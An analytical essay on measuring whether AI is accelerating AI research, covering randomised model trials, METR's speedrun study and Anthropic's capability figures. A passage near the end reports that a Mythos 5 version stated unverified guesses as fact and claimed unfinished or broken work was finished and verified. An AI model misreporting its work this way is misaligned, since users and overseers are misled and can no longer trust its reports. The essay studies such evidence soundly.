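A lab can measure how research responds to better AI without assuming a growth rate or waiting for its next models, because it can still run its old ones. If it randomly gives some researchers an older model and others a newer one in the same month, the difference in their results shows how much the extra capability helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for AI companies to run such a trial, because existing surveys measure the total gain from AI, not the gain from one more unit of capability.

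### A trial with two models

To illustrate such a trial, suppose a lab has 32 small research teams and two models that are six ECI points apart, or about five months of progress at Claude's recent pace.

1. Each team chooses a month's work on making training more efficient before it knows which model it will get. Otherwise, teams with the newer model might add low-value jobs that only this model makes easy.
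2. The lab draws lots, and 16 teams get each model. It assigns whole teams because colleagues share code.
3. Every team gets the same tools, the same computing power for experiments and the same budget for running its model, so that the trial doesn't mix better AI with more AI.
4. After a month, reviewers who don't know which model a team used rerun its changes. They count only the efficiency gains that they would accept into the lab's own training code.

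Suppose the typical gain is 4% with the older model and 5% with the newer one. If new progress is proportional to research effort, the lab got 1.25 times as much effort from the same people and chips with the newer model. Over the 6 ECI points between the models, that is an increase in effort of ln(1.25)/6, or 3.7%, per point, which makes θ about 0.24. Teams with the newer model would have needed a gain of about 10% to reach the threshold of roughly 15% per point.

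This calculation needs no speedup multiplier. What the teams would have achieved without AI is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels when we divide one group's result by the other's. The lab therefore doesn't need the no-AI baseline that METR found hard to maintain, but to learn its multiplier it would have to add a group of teams that work without AI.

The gap between the models has to be fairly large. If luck typically moves a team's result up or down by a factor of 1.65, the estimate has a standard error of about three percentage points per ECI point. A result of 3.7% is then clearly below the threshold but can't be distinguished from zero. To get the same precision with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are one ECI point apart, the lab would need more than 1,100 teams.

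With three models, the lab could also see whether feedback has been getting stronger. If a model another six points back gave a typical gain of 3.6%, research effort would have risen by 1.8% per point over the first six points and by 3.7% per point over the next six. Making the same comparison with surveys would require running them at three dates.

### Model versions in other professions

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. Their tasks were not AI research and took about 26 minutes on average. Having any model raised base pay per minute, which mostly reflects speed, by 81%. But each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by only 8%. At that rate, an 81% gain would take about seven years, and ChatGPT had been out for only three.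 So most of the gain came from having AI at all, and dividing it by the years since ChatGPT's release would have greatly overstated the benefit of newer models. The true effect of newer models may be even smaller than 8% a year, because Merali's regression treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022.

The quality of participants' work barely depended on which model they used. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone earned grades between 5 and 6 out of 7, or higher, but people who used them scored about 4.3, as did people who used much weaker models. A model with a higher benchmark score therefore does not necessarily improve the work people do with it. However, Merali's participants had only a text chat with few tools, so better models could make a much larger difference for researchers whose AI agents run code.

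In an earlier trial with 300 translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster. In Epoch AI's data, a tenfold increase corresponds to about 15 ECI points, so the speedup was about 0.8% per point. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others, so the average gain in such a trial may be a poor guide to the gain for staff at a leading AI lab.

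### The expenditure horizon

The closest study on AI research itself is METR (2026), published in July. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) had already pointed out in April that such a contest's history gives a rough idea of how much human effort its progress took.

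METR started six AI models from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each model worked alone for up to five days, with a budget of up to $10,000 for its own running costs and experiments. METR then reran the claimed improvements many times because training times vary from run to run. It estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record.

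An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as human labour of equal cost. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 came out highest, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour:

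| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

This provides much of what the imaginary trial needs, because older and newer models work on the same problem under the same budget. But we can't convert the horizons into a gain per ECI point, because some are zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. More importantly, a horizon measures a limited contribution, not a lasting rise in research effort. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. If so, running an agent twice would not double the gain. The $3,300 for Opus 4.8 is about 1.3% of the $250,000 that METR estimates for all the human labour in the contest.

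The study also measures AI working alone, while most researchers work with it. METR would like to add a curve for people with AI help, but says the experiment is hard to organise. METR gave each model only one long run, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, probably because its setup was inefficient. The results are already dated. *METR introduces a new metric*, an article on the news site The Decoder, noted that METR had not tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which could do better.

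Two of METR's precautions would matter in a lab's own trial. A newer model may have seen more of the answers during training. When METR started some runs from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 applied improvements it knew from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results, and a lab could avoid the problem by using unpublished research. METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. He rejected some as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. The changes he found acceptable accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

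### Experiments on the returns to research

Even a perfect measurement of θ would leave *r* unknown, and estimates of *r* from historical data fall on both sides of the value that matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that labs randomly vary how much research labour and computing power for experiments each team receives. This would show how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle using data on the labs' past spending. The paper describes the experiment as expensive and suggests using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people.

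An even easier method would be for a lab to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. But a doubling is small enough that their answers would look similar whether bottlenecks were weak or severe. The table assumes that people and compute matter equally at the start and that doubling both doubles new progress.

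| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (compute is a severe bottleneck) | 1.33× | 1.8× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× |
| Unlimited (researchers can replace compute) | 1.5× | 5.5× |

Few managers could tell 1.33 from 1.5 by intuition. Asking them about ten times as many researchers makes the cases much easier to tell apart, but they would have to imagine a lab unlike any they have run.

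Both the survey and the experiment measure λ, how progress responds to more effort today, but *r* also depends on β, how much harder research gets as efficiency rises. To estimate β, a lab could let equally large teams start from two versions of its training code, one twice as efficient as the other. If λ is 1, gains of 4% a month from the older code and 2% from the newer would mean an *r* of 1. If the teams with the newer code managed 3%, *r* would be 2.4, so a modest error in either measurement could change the conclusion. Researchers would also remember what had worked on the older code. A new, unpublished problem would avoid this, but they would have to work on it until they had doubled efficiency, which would itself produce a small time series.

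Anyone running an experiment on returns also has to decide whose effort to count. In the speedrun, the human cost of a 1% improvement hardly changed from January 2025 onward while the training time fell by about half, which implies a β near zero and a very large *r*. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. In the contest's early months, a 1% improvement had cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly borrowing methods that other researchers had already paid to develop.

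### Data that companies could publish

Companies could supply some of the missing numbers from their own records. The economists say the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the labs, how research spending is divided between inputs, and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of technical advances. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures, many of which concern human oversight of AI research. The table matches the measures relevant to acceleration with the data the economists requested.

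| Quantity | Requests in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Measures proposed by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Training compute of models since 2024 | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| Growth of research effort | Spending on experiments and inference over time; staff by role and seniority; total research spending and an index of input prices | Number of researchers; division of compute between activities; compute's share of research spending |
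| Response of effort to capability | A randomised trial of extra capability; returns to spending on AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Efficiency gains at several scales of training | None |

Chan and colleagues expect headcount and spending shares to be relatively easy for companies to track, while trials with people take much more work. They warn that trials at different dates are hard to compare because participants differ in skill, which is another reason to test several models at once. For sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, which might publish only industry totals. Totals would help measure the growth of research effort across the industry, but they would hide whether feedback had become strong at a single lab.

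According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now report several similar measures, including contributor productivity, but neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation.

### Beyond the newest model

An experiment can compare only existing models, on research problems that are open now. The next six ECI points could add much more or much less to research effort than the last six did. An experiment at today's efficiency also cannot show how hard it will be to find improvements when efficiency is ten times higher.

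Staff have also built their tools and habits around the newest model, so an older one may do worse in the trial than it did when it was new. Suppose teams with the older model gained 4% but would have gained 4.5% with tools that suited it. The gain from capability would then be 1.8% per ECI point, and the other half of the measured 3.7% would come from the mismatch. In the first weeks after a release, the trial could instead understate the gain from capability, because nobody has yet learned to use the new model well. Merali gave participants a practice session with their assigned model, but research teams would probably need weeks of practice.

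The trial also produces better training code, not a better model. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, counts a sequence of AI systems as self-improving only if each helps to produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. To test this, a lab would have to train two models, one with each group's changes, and give them to new teams. A lab could afford this with small models, but they may be too weak to help with research. With leading models, it would take two full training runs and the lab would have to wait a whole model generation. Sunehag also points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more total work, if machines do more of that work. A lab that recorded only its researchers' hours would miss this increase in total work.

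Finally, the elasticities can change after the trial. A lab could repeat the trial after each major release and include the same two older models every time. Since those models would stay the same, any change in the gain between them would have to come from the research problems or the way people work.

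## What do the developers' figures show so far?

If a lab gives some teams an older model and others a newer one, it can tell that the model caused the difference between them. A capability trend has no control group, so it can accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI's help in research. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8.

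By Greenblatt's rough formula, AI would have had to make researchers nearly five times as productive by the spring of 2024 to have caused all of that speedup. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, algorithmic progress has to go 2.35 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, and with the same chips that takes about 4.7 times the labour. Two years later, Anthropic's staff didn't claim that large a gain even for Mythos Preview.

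The tools of the time make such a gain very implausible. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. People were copying short snippets of code from a chatbot. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat until 2025, and Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025.

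A more likely cause is a change in how labs trained their models. During 2024 they began using large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, that September. Epoch's later data, which run to September 2026, show the index rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, then, the pace rose once, when AI could hardly have been the cause, and has stayed about level since.

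### The jump at Mythos Preview

Two years later a similar bend appeared in Anthropic's scores, and by then AI was doing enough of the work to be a plausible cause. Anthropic calculates its in-house version of the ECI from about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The slope ratio uses only the Claude models that beat all earlier ones, each at its highest score. The breakpoint between the two lines is one of the three models before the newest.

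With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The 67.4 slope covers only about two months, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos on 7 April.

Some outside readers took the higher ratio at face value. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace amount to more than eight months of progress, and projecting that pace forward gives AI that can automate all AI research by early 2027. Even these readers tended to think Mythos was an outlier.

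The ratio depends heavily on when Anthropic announced the model. The company later put Mythos 5.8 points above a line through its earlier models, which rose 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 lay on that line, Mythos was about eight points ahead of it. Eight points in 61 days is 3.6 times the pace of that line. The ratio would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, and 7 if it had announced it a month earlier. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

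The score is also uncertain. Anthropic has few benchmarks hard enough to score Mythos precisely, and it warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could emphasise or hide the model's strengths. The size of the bend varied significantly when Anthropic changed the data and method to test the result. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used Claude to convert the Mythos score to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump, although at least one older score in his conversion doesn't match Epoch's.

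Part of the jump may also have come from size, since Mythos belongs to a new class of models above Opus. If Anthropic used an unusually large training run to build it, some of the eight points came from added computing power, and the company would need another such increase to repeat the gain.

### Human research or AI help?

Anthropic based its view that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress partly on indirect arguments, such as the weak link between staff productivity and overall progress. For direct evidence, it interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had not had significant help from the AI models of the time.

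Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advances are sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail. Its account of the external testing covers what the testers found about the model's abilities, but not whether anyone agreed with the company about the cause of the jump.

Even if everyone answered accurately, the interviews only establish who made the discoveries, while the speedup multiplier depends on when those discoveries would have come without AI. If Claude's coding help let a team finish its experiments in four months instead of six, the research would have gone 1.5 times as fast even if every idea came from a human. Small gains spread over hundreds of projects would be even harder to find through interviews, because there would be no single advance to ask about. So the interviews suggest that AI is unlikely to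 have come up with the key methods, but they don't show how much it sped up the people who did.

The developers of the next models had access to better AI help than the developers of Mythos did. An external tester gave Mythos an unpublished machine learning problem, and Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement what Mythos found. Mythos missed the last insight partly because it judged its own ideas badly and tested too few hypotheses. The problem also had quick, clear feedback, which most AI research lacks.

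Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on the slope. After talking with employees and watching their work, the officer judged that Mythos did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. That is relevant to automation, but a model that is far from replacing researchers can still speed up their work.

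### Where the next models fell

If Mythos had doubled Anthropic's pace, the effect should appear in later models. The table compares five models with the straight-line trend through the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Position on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 5.8 points above the old line |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 point above, within the usual error |
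| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | on the line |
| Mythos 5 | June | above the line, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | above the line, level with Mythos 5 |

Opus 4.7 is usually cited against the claim that eight months of progress came in two, because it landed almost exactly on the old trend. This is evidence against a general leap across Anthropic's models. But it is little evidence about how much Mythos helped, since Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos and seven weeks after staff first got access to Mythos. Opus 4.8 is a slightly better test, but it too belongs to a smaller class of models than Mythos, and Anthropic found that it did not advance the company's capability frontier.

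Anthropic placed Mythos 5 about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, and concluded that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate. If both models lie the same distance above the line, progress jumped once and then continued at its old slope. At 67 points a year, the fastest rate inferred from the jump, Mythos 5 would have scored about 11 points more than Mythos Preview after two months. Anthropic describes the actual difference as modest, so that rate did not hold.

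A lasting doubling is much harder to rule out. Between 7 April and 24 July, the old pace would have added four points to the score, and a doubled pace would have added eight. Anthropic gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. That interval is 9.3 points wide, more than twice the four-point difference between the two cases. Some of the error probably affects all the models alike and would cancel when their scores are compared, but a lab still can't tell from three and a half months of scores whether its pace has doubled.

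Opus 5 is the first Opus model to score above the line, eight weeks after the release of Opus 4.8, which scored on it. Its score is nominally the highest Anthropic has measured, but it is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3, so Anthropic leaves Opus 5 out of the slope calculation. The company doesn't interpret the result as a further change in slope, though it calls the picture inconclusive. Opus 5 catching up with a larger model so quickly could be an early effect of AI help, or Anthropic may have learned to get the quality of Mythos out of a smaller model.

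### A sustained doubling

For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that it did not observe "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of our AI progress". It repeated the wording for Opus 5. The wording describes a pace that AI has doubled and that stays doubled, but it sets no condition on how much the company spends on people and chips.

Anthropic also uses internal measures to decide whether AI has caused such a change. These combine estimates of staff productivity with indicators of how much of its research output has AI assistance. It publishes little of this for competitive reasons. In July it interpreted the measures as showing a meaningful acceleration but not yet a lasting doubling, with most of the benefit in engineering rather than in research judgement. It saw no sudden change when staff began to use Opus 5. Anthropic would have expected staff to adopt the model faster if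 it had been a bigger practical advance than its score suggested.

Anthropic shared some of this evidence, taken from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, with outside reviewers at METR for their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Most readers have to take the conclusion on trust, which matters more now that the public tests are no longer useful. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks and treat failure as proof that a model could not speed up research much, but recent models exceed the best human results on nearly all of those tasks.

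It has replaced some of that evidence with examples of mistakes. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model presented an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one of these, the model rebuilt a reporting tool and said it was verified from end to end, but the tool failed as soon as the user ran it. Such mistakes are a good argument against letting the model work alone, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of research, because an assistant that makes a bad mistake in one session out of twenty can still save its users a lot of time.

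The later verdicts have been the same. Anthropic (2026) found that Sonnet 5, from the end of June, was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation and did not cross the threshold. In September, Anthropic reported that the ability of Mythos 5.1 to accelerate its research was "in line with current trends", and that METR's external tests were consistent with this. But if AI's help has been growing from model to model, a model in line with the trend gives more help than the last one did.

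The imaginary lab with weak feedback would meet Anthropic's threshold without self-sustaining feedback. To find how much feedback a lasting doubling takes in general, we can set the change in the pace to zero in the earlier equation. If *r*θ is below one and outside inputs keep growing at a constant rate, the pace settles at

1 / (1 − *r*θ)

times the pace without AI. A lasting doubling therefore requires an *r*θ of 0.5, only half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, and if a third of that comes from larger training runs, algorithmic progress has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an *r*θ of 0.6.

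Taken at face value, the fourfold staff estimate gave an *r*θ of about 0.56, well below the level at which acceleration sustains itself. But if that value were right and stayed constant, algorithmic progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its pace without AI, close to Anthropic's threshold. With the allowance for limited computing power, *r*θ was 0.31, and progress would settle at only 1.4 or 1.5 times its pace without AI. Evidence that feedback is too weak to sustain itself is therefore not evidence that Anthropic is far from that threshold.

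The threshold can also miss self-sustaining feedback, because a lab only slightly above the critical level, with fixed staff and chips, could need about ten years to double its pace. The threshold would probably give an early warning if feedback were strong or spending were growing fast.

Other developers have chosen similar measures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined its highest level of AI self-improvement as either a superhuman research agent or a model that brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI described this level as recursive self-improvement, but by the formula above, a lab could sustain a fivefold pace with an *r*θ of 0.8 as long as its outside inputs kept growing.

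The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave no number. One level applied if developers had used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and a separate level applied if a model could fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams at a comparable cost. Both companies use the historical trend as their baseline, so any speedup from growing budgets counts towards the threshold. Anthropic's wording avoids this in principle because it covers only the speedup caused by AI, but the company then has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

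### Who leads the research?

Anthropic began publishing a different kind of figure in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its index of research automation gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

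Unlike most speedup figures, this measurement was taken at two dates. But it tracks who leads the work rather than how fast the work goes. A project that Claude leads might take a tenth of the time it would have otherwise, or it might take just as long while its supervisor does something else. Claude can also speed up work it doesn't lead. Anthropic says that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

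If the work Claude leads takes people no time, the rest goes no faster than before, and every project needs both kinds of work, then the multiplier rises from 1.01 to 1.35 in half a year. Claude gains seven ECI points in that time, so the multiplier grows by about 4% per point, far below the 15% that the nine economists' calibration requires. If Claude's share rose by another 25 percentage points in the next half-year, the gain would be 6% per point. The assumptions are crude, and Claude's existing help with the other 74% of the work could make the true figure higher or lower, depending on whether that help has been growing.

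The choice of rater could matter as much. A model that judges work by other versions of itself might credit Claude with leading a project when a person had made the important choices in a meeting. If Anthropic switched to a newer model as the rater between February and August, some of the rise could come from that change. A constant bias would matter less, because nobody doubts that the share has gone up a lot. People could check the ratings by judging a sample of the same projects without knowing how the model rated them.

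Other measures at Anthropic have risen too. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. A model that could see how each session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This shows improvement in the skill that the company says AI still lacks most, but it doesn't mean that Mythos has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

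### A higher level and a steady rate

Naam doubts that any of this has sped up AI progress, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI is still improving, but no faster than before. He also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Epoch's index fits the first part of his argument well. Since early 2025, AI has gone from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it, while the index has kept rising at about 14 or 15 points a year. If OpenAI's results are as flat as Naam thinks, they suggest more specifically that better models don't necessarily help much more with research. The economists found the least evidence on that link. But a fixed set of tasks that a model attempts alone can miss what the model adds when it works with an expert.

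Anthropic, by contrast, claims that models are improving at an accelerating rate, because the length of task they can complete now doubles about every four months, where it used to double every seven. That is 1.75 times the earlier pace, but the company's own examples suggest that the acceleration isn't continuing. The length of task Claude models could complete grew from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours the year after. That is a more than 22-fold increase in the first year and an eightfold increase in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't show a pace that is still rising. The larger increase also came before Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code.

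In the same article, Anthropic argues that progress will compound even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. People would set research directions, a small part of the work, and Claude would do the rest. That would make each researcher far more productive, but it doesn't imply that productivity would keep growing. If setting directions takes 5% of the effort and people still do it, the simple formula for automation limits research to 20 times its original speed.

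Dario Amodei goes further than the article. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and he considers AI that builds AI one reason for faster progress. If he means only that AI now contributes to its own improvement, he and Naam disagree less than it seems. AI's growing help could be keeping the pace from falling, as in the imaginary lab with weak feedback.

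But we would see the same steady pace if AI had contributed almost nothing and growing budgets had sustained progress on their own. Naam's evidence therefore counts against strong feedback much more than against a large speedup. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know how quickly progress would have slowed without AI, which depends on how fast the labs' spending on people and chips has grown and how quickly research has been getting harder.
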